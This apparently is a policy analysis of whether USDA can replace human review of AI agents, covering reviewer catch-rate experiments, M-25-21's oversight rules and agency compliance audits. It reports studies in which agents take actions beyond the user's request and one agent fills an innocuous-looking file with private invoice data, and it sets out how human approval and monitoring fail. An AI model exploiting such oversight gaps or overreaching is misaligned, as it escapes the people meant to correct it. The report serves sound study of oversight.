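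The third premise, that case-by-case review cannot continue, is therefore true of only some work. A staff shortage makes it impossible to approve each small step a high-volume agent takes, or to read all the output of software that does far more than people ever did, such as software that checks every connection on a network. If Rojas had tasks like these in mind, he was probably right.

His premise is much weaker for decisions that employees already made one at a time. In a hypothetical lending office, an AI system recommends outcomes for 100 loan applications a day, and a proper check takes an hour. If each loan officer spends six hours a day on checks, checking every recommendation takes 16.7 officers. If 20 of the recommendations are denials, checking only those takes 3.3. Before it adopted the system, the office must have had enough officers to decide all 100 applications. If a quarter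 of them left, the rest could still check the 20 denials, unless the office had moved them to other work.

USDA already runs one program with too few staff to examine each case. Its employees use charge cards to buy fuel and maintenance for department vehicles, and in 2025 they made 1,115,177 purchases worth about $120 million. According to USDA, three employees oversaw the program for half the year and one employee for the other half. A single overseer checking every purchase would have about five seconds for each. The program instead used data analysis to find areas of concern and sent monthly reports to the department's agencies. USDA credits its monitoring with better compliance with the training rules for cardholders, but it does not say how much misuse went unnoticed.

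The card program shows that a very small staff can maintain some human oversight of a large volume of transactions. It is a weaker model for decisions about people, because mistakes there can do harm that the department cannot reverse. A department short of reviewers can assign them first to decisions where such harm is possible, and use AI for only as many of those decisions as the reviewers can check.

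## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

USDA's loss from ending case-by-case review would depend on how many errors the reviewers would have caught. The help-desk calculation was based on the assumption that they catch every error. In experiments published in 2026, people who approved an AI agent's actions or checked its finished work caught about 14 to 76 percent of the errors, depending on the task and what they could see.

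### Findings from before AI agents

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process can add to its human operator's problems instead of removing them. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators who rarely run the process by hand lose the skill to take over. Even a motivated person cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens, and both problems get worse as the machine gets more reliable.

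*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and concluded that people are unable to do what the policies ask of them. Green also thought the policies gave agencies a false sense of security about faulty software. Rojas could cite the first conclusion, but Green's remedy is stricter than anything Rojas proposed. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

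*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mainly in decision tasks. Combinations did better at creating content and at tasks where people outperformed the AI. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) reports that in one experiment on detecting fake reviews, the AI alone was 73 percent accurate, and giving people the final decision made the results worse.

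Those experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before current models, and their benchmark is demanding. A caseworker and an AI system could beat the AI alone and still count as a failure if an expert alone would have done better. Results also depend on how people and AI work together. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI systems beat people alone and AI alone, because people and AI made different errors. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first is more likely to repeat its errors.

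### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias can be very strong even among professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

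The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI system's errors less often when doing so took extra work.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, and the evidence was weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9 percent of the general public followed incorrect AI advice, compared with 4 percent of cadets at the US Military Academy. USDA's loan officers and inspectors may therefore do better than the volunteers and paid testers in many experiments.

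Reviewers also pay less attention when errors are rare. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden error, such as a billing function that ignored refunds. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors (39 percent), and in 79 percent of the misses they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

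In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the required one, but that check often could not expose the error, such as when they reran the example supplied with the task. To find the refund error, they had to read the code closely or think to enter a charge and an equal refund.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the error came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the low-prevalence effect in vision research, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. If one success is enough to make reviewers less careful, they will rarely be careful when checking an agent that is right 98 times out of 100.

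### Time, skill and habit

Participants in that study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the error. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites similar evidence from government work, where patent examiners search less and grant more patents when a promotion leaves them fewer hours for each application.

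Giving reviewers more time doesn't prevent every error. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI advice to estimate the share of tumor cells in tissue images. They changed a correct judgment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent, and the rate was the same with and without time pressure. In those cases, however, time pressure made their estimates less accurate.

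Beginner programmers fixed 17 percent of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though these groups had only six and seven people. Relying on AI early may prevent people from acquiring the skill they need to catch errors. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), novices who inspected software specifications with ChatGPT's help found fewer flaws, and those who started with its help learned less. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, summarize the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". They want developers and employers to give overseers much more support, including rotation between duties and practice at the underlying work.

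USDA can draw on its remaining experienced staff for now, but their successors may never have decided a loan application without AI. How fast staff lose that skill in real offices is uncertain. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks.

The lowest catch rate comes from people who approved an AI agent's commands one by one. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 testers and replaced one routine permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the testers blocked it 13.6 percent of the time. The rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A help-desk employee who approved 20 steps per ticket would reach the fiftieth request during the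 third ticket.

Anthropic published this result to explain why it was replacing most human approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that approvals work badly. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been more careless than they would be at work. But other evidence also suggests that constant requests wear people down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and files and found that in 80 of them the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. Some had done so to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session.

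### What reviewers can see

A reviewer can also miss an error because the request leaves out the relevant facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, but the agent has filled the file with raw invoice data.

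The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval request refused 45 percent of the unsafe actions. Those who also saw the user's original instruction, the agent's earlier steps and a statement of what the action would do refused 76 percent. The fuller display roughly doubled the median decision time, from 16 to 33 seconds, and raised the average workload score from 27 to 43 out of 100. It also made people more suspicious in general, as they refused 14 percent of legitimate requests instead of 8 percent. Most of the gain came from the added facts, since a plain chronological log of the same facts did almost as well, and the remaining difference could be chance.

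*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to what Rojas proposed. Twelve employees of a technology firm imagined returning to a task that an agent had finished, and judged whether its answer was correct. They recognized 39 to 65 percent of the wrong answers, depending on how the display summarized the agent's work. They did worst with a flowchart of the agent's steps, because they tended to trust an answer when the process looked reasonable. In a follow-up with another design, 12 people found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they were wrong.

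These samples are tiny, and the agent ran on an older model, GPT-4o. Still, reviewing actions afterward doesn't remove the weaknesses of human review. If agents "report back" to USDA staff, the staff have to spot errors in the reports, and reports that describe sensible steps may be the most misleading.

Asking people for approval less often does not necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 60 percent of these seven and 6 percent of the actions the task required, spending about eight seconds on each decision.

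Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The rules cut requests from 18 to 11, but the group blocked only 40 percent of the excess actions. Participants had mostly chosen the rule "ask", and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the excess actions. Some excess actions were arguably welcome. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the group's blocking rate rises to 68 percent.

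### When review reduces errors

Reviewers also overturn output that was correct. Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and o the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. Then:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)o

Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 applications and gets 2 percent of them wrong. The department pays people to review every file, and they catch half of the errors but wrongly overturn 1 percent of the correct decisions. They fix 100 errors and introduce 98 new ones, so the total falls from 200 to 198, an error rate of 1.98 percent.

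| Errors caught (d) | Correct outputs overturned (o) | Final error rate if the AI gets 2% wrong | Final error rate if the AI gets 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 1% | 2.71% | 18.08% |
| 50% | 5% | 5.90% | 14.00% |
| 50% | 1% | 1.98% | 10.80% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.10% | 10.08% |
| 90% | 1% | 1.18% | 2.80% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.30% | 2.08% |

Review lowers the error rate only if d ÷ o is greater than (1 − e) ÷ e, where d is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject, o is the share of correct outputs they reject, and e is the AI's error rate. When the AI gets 2 percent wrong, reviewers must be more than 49 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a correct one. When it gets 20 percent wrong, they need to be only more than four times as likely. Review therefore helps most with unreliable software. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human checking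 cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent.

Hossain's volunteers were about five times as likely to refuse an unsafe request as a legitimate one, with either display, and Yan's participants were about ten times as likely, both far below 49 times. If 2 percent of an agent's requests were unsafe, Hossain's volunteers, refusing at the same rates, would decide wrongly in 9.3 percent of cases with the ordinary request and 14.4 percent with the fuller display. These figures are only illustrative, because people who seldom saw an unsafe request would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds.

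The formula's most serious simplification is counting every error equally. A wrong refusal may delay someone briefly, but private data sent to the wrong place cannot be recovered. If one unsafe action does as much harm as 50 wrong refusals, review at the volunteers' rates reduces total harm by 37 percent with the ordinary request and by 62 percent with the fuller display. Review starts to reduce total harm when one unsafe action does as much harm as about nine wrong refusals.

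The formula also treats d and o as fixed, although reviewers seem to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare and the workload is heavy. It assumes that reviewers correct every error they catch and that nobody corrects errors later on appeal. It leaves out the cost of the reviewers' time. An agency using the formula has to measure all three quantities on its own work, and USDA does not appear to have published any of them.

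### Dropping review or concentrating it

One could conclude from this evidence that human review isn't worth keeping, and Anthropic came close to that conclusion for routine commands. Its automated check, which uses AI to examine each command, blocked 89.0 percent of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to testers. The testers blocked only six that the check would have allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate to 89.6 percent. On those numbers, a department with such a check would gain almost nothing by also making people approve every command.

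But that argument depends on having the replacement. If an agency removes the reviewers without replacing them, the catch rate falls from 13.6 percent to zero, and Rojas's safeguards do not directly test an agent's decisions. Even Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The alternative is to review fewer things more carefully. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of requests to run a command but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, which suggests that people engage more when they have a real decision to make. Good tools also help. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court cases that creditors stood to win because the defendant had not responded. Those with an AI assistant were more accurate and generally finished 24 to 34 percent faster.

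SNAP provides food benefits, which USDA funds and the states administer. From October 2027, states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more will have to pay part of the cost of those benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used USDA's quality-control data to simulate two ways for states to check cases before paying. In the first, staff searched the cases that a statistical model ranked as riskiest. In the second, AI flagged specific discrepancies and staff checked those first, starting with the riskiest cases. The first method cost about seven times as much as the second.

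That result comes from assumptions, not a working system. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80 percent of the time, while searching one part of a file takes 10 minutes and succeeds 50 percent of the time. The advantage held when he varied these figures, but no AI can flag a job that the applicant never mentioned. The AI also looks for errors while a person decides what to do about them, which is the reverse of the division of labor Rojas wanted.

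The number of cases people need to review also depends on the AI system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems with nearly equal accuracy. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39 percent of its cases and the other 30 percent. That difference matters when a department short of reviewers buys software.

Concentrated review works only if somebody checks the reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends capping each reviewer's workload and planting known errors among the cases to see how many the reviewer catches. It also recommends leaving some decisions entirely to people so that they keep their skills.

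*Counting the Bandages* (2026) proposes that an agency stop reviewing a type of task only after completing about 3/q audits in a row without finding an error, where q is the error rate it can accept. For a rate of 1 percent, that means 300 audits. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding no errors in 300 audits would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. This assumes that auditors recognize every error. If they catch only half, the agency needs about 600 audits.

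There is a good case for dropping human review of an agent's individual steps, because people approve them by habit and an automated check may do better. But the case is poor for decisions like loan denials, which are few enough for a loan officer to read properly.

### Responsibility and blame

A reviewer may be worth having for reasons other than catching errors. If a loan officer signs a denial, the farmer or a court can ask that officer to explain it. Reviewers can also refuse to cooperate with a manager who wants an AI agent to favor certain applicants, because the agent's decisions need their approval.

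Even poor reviewers can deter this kind of misuse. If each improper payment has an independent 13.6 percent chance of being noticed, someone who makes ten has a 77 percent chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.864^10). That may be enough to discourage a person who could lose their job, though there is little reason to think it would reduce the agent's own mistakes. Random checks after payment could also deter people if nobody could predict which payments would be checked. Deterrence is therefore a reason to have people inspect an agent's work, but not necessarily to have them approve every action in advance.

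The usual reply is that a nominal reviewer only absorbs blame. When a reviewer with 72 seconds per file approves a bad denial, the agency can say a human made the decision, even though it never gave that person the means to make one. Green argued that oversight policies let agencies and vendors avoid accountability this way. Dissanayake and colleagues concluded that final approval alone does not make someone meaningfully responsible, because people can approve work they do not understand. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say the usual displays create "an illusion of accountability".

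The reply is convincing about reviewers who lack time or information, but it does not show that nobody should be responsible. Phogat argued at the conference that whoever uses AI remains responsible for the consequences. At an agency, that would include the officials who chose the agent, set the reviewers' workload and decided which cases reviewers would see. A nominal reviewer can make it harder to hold those officials to account. Such a reviewer's signature may also leave a farmer worse off than an admission that nobody checked the file, because a farmer who believes a loan officer studied the application has less reason to appeal.

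## What federal rules require

No government-wide AI policy requires a person to approve every AI output. The main rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) known as M-25-21. An agency can follow it and still let AI agents act first in many tasks, probably including some that Rojas had in mind. But where AI drives decisions on loans, benefits or food safety, the agency must test the AI in advance, provide human oversight and, when appropriate, offer a way to appeal. The memorandum does not exempt agencies that are short of staff.

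M-25-21 appears to be unchanged since April 2025. It is still on the White House list of OMB memoranda, and the government's personnel office treated it as binding in August 2026. OMB's later additions mostly concern other matters. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to report every high-impact use individually. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets two principles for the AI that agencies buy, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Neither principle determines who checks the AI's work.

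### Which AI is high-impact

The strictest rules in M-25-21 apply only to high-impact AI. This is AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
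- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

The memorandum also lists 15 categories of use presumed to be high-impact. Several cover USDA's work, including food safety mechanisms, decisions on loans and benefits, checks on whether someone still qualifies for a benefit, and fraud detection. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a particular use does not meet the definition. The agency must publish a summary of each such decision.

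The memorandum does not cover simple automation, such as a script that resets passwords by following fixed rules. An agent that uses a language model to decide whose password to reset does count as AI under its definition.

### The seven minimum practices

For each high-impact use, an agency must:

1. test the AI before deployment, in ways that reflect the results it expects in the real world
2. complete an impact assessment, which somebody who did not help develop the AI reviews and an official signs to accept the risk
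3. monitor the AI in use, with periodic human review where feasible
4. train and assess the people who operate it
5. ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases"
6. give people affected by its decisions timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
7. let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

The memorandum does not define "suitable". Of the five arrangements described earlier, a human in the loop would clearly satisfy the oversight requirement, and no human role would clearly fail it. A human on the loop probably satisfies it if that person has time to intervene. After-the-fact review is harder to judge, because "intervention" suggests being able to change the outcome, which a later reviewer cannot always do. Appeals alone are probably not enough, because the memorandum lists them as a separate requirement.

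Under the oversight requirement, the AI must also have a fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm, when this is practicable and consistent with the agency's existing practices. For an agent that handles payments, the fail-safe might be a limit above which it has to stop and wait for an employee.

A footnote to the clause gives the example of an AI safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm. Requiring a person to approve its activation "would not be practicable", but the agency must still work out appropriate oversight and accountability for it. This is the clearest evidence that M-25-21 allows AI to act without prior approval, even in high-impact uses.

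The footnote can also support the opposite argument. It exempts the safety mechanism from human approval because the mechanism must act quickly, which implies that approval may be suitable when there is time for it, and a loan denial can usually wait a day. The text doesn't settle the point, so an agency that let AI deny loans first and checked a sample later could defend its choice, though with some difficulty.

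The appeal requirement leaves similar gaps. M-25-21 lets an agency use its existing appeals process and does not define "timely", so a farmer could win an appeal too late for planting. The Biden administration's version of the memorandum required agencies to notify affected people and let them opt out of the AI, but M-25-21 has no equivalent requirement (Langevin, 2026, *Who Governs Government AI?*). A farmer may therefore have a right to human review without knowing that an AI system was involved.

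### Whether a staff shortage is an excuse

M-25-21 directs agencies to "allocate appropriate resources" to carry it out, so the starting assumption is that an agency will find the staff. Some requirements have qualifiers. For example, periodic human review applies "where feasible", and a department that has lost a fifth of its workforce could argue that frequent review is not feasible. The core requirement to ensure suitable oversight has no such qualifier.

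An agency that cannot meet a requirement can seek a waiver from its chief AI officer, whose job also includes promoting AI. The officer must find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The finding must be based on a risk assessment of the specific system and its context. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary and justification, as far as law and government-wide policy allow.

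A staff shortage could support the second ground for a particular system. If a farm loan office had lost so many loan officers that it could not check an AI system's recommendations before planting season, the chief AI officer could argue that requiring human oversight would delay loans that farmers urgently need. But neither Rojas's general statement that the department lacks resources nor a department-wide headcount would justify a waiver.

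The officer would also have to explain why lighter oversight was impossible, because M-25-21 does not require approval of each case. In the help-desk example, one or two people could read the riskiest tickets and a sample of the rest. Few offices lack the staff for that, though the case for a waiver is stronger if the only employee who could spot the errors has left.

Pilot programs are exempt from the minimum practices if they are "of limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. People who may interact with the AI should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. Under this exemption, USDA could lawfully try Rojas's arrangement on a few tasks and measure the error rate. But the memorandum sets no maximum size or length, so a pilot could gradually become regular use.

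Under M-25-21, an agency must "safely discontinue" a high-impact use that fails to meet the minimum practices and has neither a waiver nor an exemption. If the department cannot provide suitable oversight for a high-impact system and has no grounds for a waiver, it therefore has to switch the system off, which is nearly the opposite of what Rojas proposed.

The memorandum sets no penalty for an agency that keeps such a system running. It also states that it creates no rights for the public, so a farmer probably could not sue USDA for violating the memorandum, although other laws might help. Enforcement depends mainly on OMB, inspectors general and Congress.

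### The four test tasks

| Task | Presumed high-impact? | Can the AI act before a person approves? |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting an employee's password | No | Yes |
| Blocking a suspicious network connection | Usually not | Yes |
| Recommending denial of a farm loan | Yes | Possibly, but approval is the safer reading |
| Flagging meat for inspection | Yes | Yes, with suitable oversight of what it fails to flag |

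Some password resets could still be high-impact. One category presumed to be high-impact is controlling access to IT systems that people use to get benefits, so resetting a farmer's login to a benefits website might qualify, even though resetting an employee's email password does not. Resetting the password to an employee account with access to sensitive information might also meet the general definition.

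A network block could qualify as high-impact if it affected critical infrastructure or access to a critical service. Even then, it would closely resemble the safety mechanism in the footnote, because it has to happen quickly to prevent harm. USDA would need to decide who watches the agent and who restores wrongly blocked connections, but nobody would have to approve each block. If Rojas was thinking mainly of security software, M-25-21 allows most of what he wanted.

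If the AI only gathers documents for a farm loan, and a loan officer studies the application and decides, the AI's output may no longer be a principal basis for the decision, in which case the minimum practices would not apply. In meat inspection, if the AI's flags determine which carcasses inspectors examine, the AI is a principal basis for not examining the others. M-25-21 notes that risks can arise when an AI system "silently declines to take an action".

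### Food benefits

M-25-21 governs federal agencies, so it probably would not cover a state that used AI to decide SNAP cases. USDA (2024) issued a framework for AI in state and local nutrition programs, but its recommendations are not binding.

The Food and Nutrition Act has long required states to follow merit-system standards, the hiring rules for career civil servants, when employing the staff who certify households for SNAP. In practice, this has generally reserved eligibility decisions for public employees, while contractors could do supporting work such as data entry.

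The requirement concerns how states employ people and does not directly address software. A state could argue that AI is a tool its employees use, which is convincing if an employee makes the decision. If an AI agent decided and an employee only read a report later, it would be hard to say that merit-system staff had certified the household. Food benefits are therefore one of the few areas where federal law may come close to requiring a human in the loop. However, Rojas did not mention food benefits, and USDA's own employees do not decide these cases.

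### When human review keeps AI out of the high-impact category

Under M-25-21, human review is a safeguard for high-impact AI. Because of the phrase "principal basis," it can also be the reason an agency does not classify a system as high-impact. If USDA removed the reviewer from such a system, it would lose that reason.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, gives the most detailed official reading. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, advises agencies that AI output generally isn't a principal basis when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. In that case, the official's own review justifies the decision. OPM's test is "functional, not formal", so having a human involved is not enough. If officials in practice approve the AI's output without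 examining the underlying record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

For an AI system that screens résumés, OPM says the official must check the application documents and be able to justify the decision from them, not just from the AI's summary. The documents must remain accessible, and the agency must establish the system's accuracy by sampling, paying particular attention to decisions that would remove an applicant. OPM consulted OMB but notes that these views are not official OMB determinations. The views apply to hiring, but OPM is interpreting the same definition that applies to loans.

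By OPM's reasoning, a lending system would still count as high-impact if the loan officer had 72 seconds per file and accepted nearly every recommendation. To keep it out of that category, the officer would have to read each file properly, which takes much of the time the AI was supposed to save. Under Rojas's arrangement, nobody reviews the case beforehand, so the AI's output would almost by definition be the principal basis for the decision. This would save the reviewer's time, but USDA would have to carry out all seven minimum practices, which also require staff.

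Critics think the test exempts too many systems. In *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the guidance generally a positive step but objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without counting as high-impact. An AI system that assesses and recommends candidates will probably affect who gets hired even if an official reads every file. The experiments on automation bias support that concern.

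Agencies have used the exception fairly often. They ruled that 110 uses in presumed high-impact categories were not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who analyzed the inventory, said many of these agencies had argued that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, a definition she called "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, proposed asking only whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would be easier to apply, but it would also cover many trivial uses, such as AI software that sorts applications by date.

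In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026), Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, accuses the Department of Homeland Security of avoiding the high-impact label by pointing to the human who reviews the output. Froude calls this a fallacy. M-25-21 partly supports the criticism, because it allows a high-impact finding "whether there is or is not human oversight", but it does not make every reviewed system high-impact. OPM's test of whether the reviewer really makes an independent judgment seems the better reading, though an outsider can rarely check whether this happens.

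### USDA's compliance

*USDA AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Alvares, 2025) supports Rojas's complaint about resources. It reports "limited dedicated funding and resources for AI" in an austere budget, limited resources for reviewing vendors' terms of service, and insufficient testing of commercial software. But Alvares, then the department's chief data and AI officer, drew a different conclusion from Rojas, warning that the lack of resources increased "the risk of improper deployments".

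The plan relies heavily on the people who run AI projects to vouch for them. USDA explored hiring an outside firm to test its AI, but Alvares relied on "evidence and testimonials from AI product leads" to determine whether projects met the minimum practices. Product leads know their systems well but also have an interest in keeping them running. For example, a testimonial that loan officers check every recommendation would not show how many errors the officers catch.

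USDA had some independent checks. Volunteers from across the department tried to get around AI products' safeguards before release, a practice called red teaming, and found numerous problems that ordinary IT testing had missed. A separate board had reviewed more than 30 proposals for generative AI and allowed over two dozen to proceed to an exploration phase. Both checks happen mainly before a system is in regular use, so neither replaces people who would notice a bad decision afterward.

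The plan states that USDA "has not developed separate waiver criteria" and reports no waivers. M-25-21 does not require an agency to write its own criteria, so this is not a breach. But it means USDA had not said in advance what kind of staff shortage, if any, would count as an unacceptable impediment.

The department then missed the 3 April 2026 deadline for putting the minimum practices in place, according to USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). Inspectors chose eight AI uses whose descriptions suggested they might be high-impact and asked for the reviews USDA should have done. The Office of the Chief Information Officer had not performed or documented them as required. This is hard to reconcile with the compliance plan, which stated that the chief AI officer reviewed every use in the inventory. The officer may have reviewed them informally, but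 nobody can check that without records.

The department also had not updated its policies for AI or adopted a generative AI policy, although the compliance plan had promised a regulation covering both by fall 2025. Of the 82 AI uses in operation, 73 lacked an authorization to operate, the formal approval that every USDA system needs before it goes into use. The inspectors blamed a process that put adopting AI ahead of controlling it. They did not blame a lack of staff, although having a smaller IT office probably made compliance harder.

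USDA agreed with all the recommendations. It promised to require an impact assessment for every AI use by the end of September 2026 and to set up a process for risk assessments and authorizations by the end of December. In March 2026, USDA was still exploring the outside testing contract and had no final date for it. There has been no public sign of an award since.

USDA last updated its public inventory of AI uses in January 2026, according to its *Super Intelligence Inventory* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for AI. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which tallies OMB's data, counts 162 uses at USDA, four of which the department labeled high-impact. That is 2.5 percent, compared with about 12 percent across the government.

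A low share may be appropriate for a department that uses AI to estimate corn and soybean yields. But GovExec's *USDA is using AI, but doesn’t have the required controls* (2026) reports that USDA also uses AI to make recommendations during permitting, and a permit can matter a great deal to the applicant. The inspectors found eight uses worth checking in the smaller 2024 inventory, twice as many as USDA labeled high-impact a year later. The tally does not show how many of the 162 uses are AI agents or whether any has a waiver, so it can't be used to judge how far USDA has already moved toward the arrangement Rojas described.

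### Enforcement at other agencies

Other agencies also struggled with the April deadline. FedScoop reported that several changed their inventories around that time, some by adding detail and some by removing the high-impact label. Removing the label may correct a mistake, but it also ends the duty to apply the minimum practices.

The published records contain little information about human oversight. Of the 445 uses that agencies labeled high-impact, AI Analytics counted 37 with an established human fail-safe and 16 with an established appeal process. Agencies reported that another 81 fail-safes and 78 appeal processes were in progress. For 317 of the uses, about 71 percent, agencies gave no answer on either safeguard, so the public cannot tell whether most high-impact federal AI has a person who can stop it. The safeguards may exist even where the answers are blank, and agencies first published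 these inventories before the deadline.

The inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which also lends to the public, found in September 2026 that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses of AI. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) describes a dispute over a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans and was missing from the agency's inventory. The inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact, but managers said it was not, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. Under M-25-21, fraud detection is presumed to be high-impact, so the managers had to explain in writing why the AI was not a principal basis for any action. The agency accepted the inspector general's recommendations.

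The agency's officials could not tell GAO (2026) why they had published no inventory before March 2026, and cited missing documentation and turnover among the staff responsible for AI reporting. The agency had also paused its use of AI until it revised its policies, and as of April 2026 it was making exceptions only for seven pilot or pre-pilot projects. An agency with weak controls and departing staff can therefore choose to use less AI, at least for a time.

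By contrast, a Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any requirement in the directive, including its list of prohibited uses, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire.

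The directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so on paper a waiver of M-25-21's minimum practices would still need a written assessment, annual certification and a report to OMB. The waiver power is broader for requirements that exist only in the directive. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center expected that any competent chief AI officer could write a justification explaining away a conflict with other policies.

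Critics and auditors also disagree about Homeland Security's AI inventory, partly because they are asking different questions. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that the department has failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. EconoTimes reports in *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) that GAO had found in February that the inventory contained the required information. EconoTimes adds that the entries give little detail about how well immigration enforcement tools perform. An inventory can contain all the required information without showing whether human reviewers ever change a result.

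## Limited permissions, network separation and monitoring as substitutes for review

For many tasks, federal rules let an AI agent act before anyone approves its work, as long as the oversight is suitable. Rojas wanted security controls to replace approval, and the fourth premise of his argument is that agents under those controls are safe enough. The controls can sharply limit the damage an agent does, but they do very little to make its decisions correct.

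### One request, from login to log

Suppose USDA has an agent prepare farm loan recommendations. For each farmer, the agent has to open an application, get a credit report from an outside company and enter "approve" or "deny" in the loan system. This design is common.

The agent should log in under its own identity, with a digital key that soon expires. If it uses a loan officer's account instead, it can open everything the officer can, and the log will list the agent's mistakes under the officer's name.

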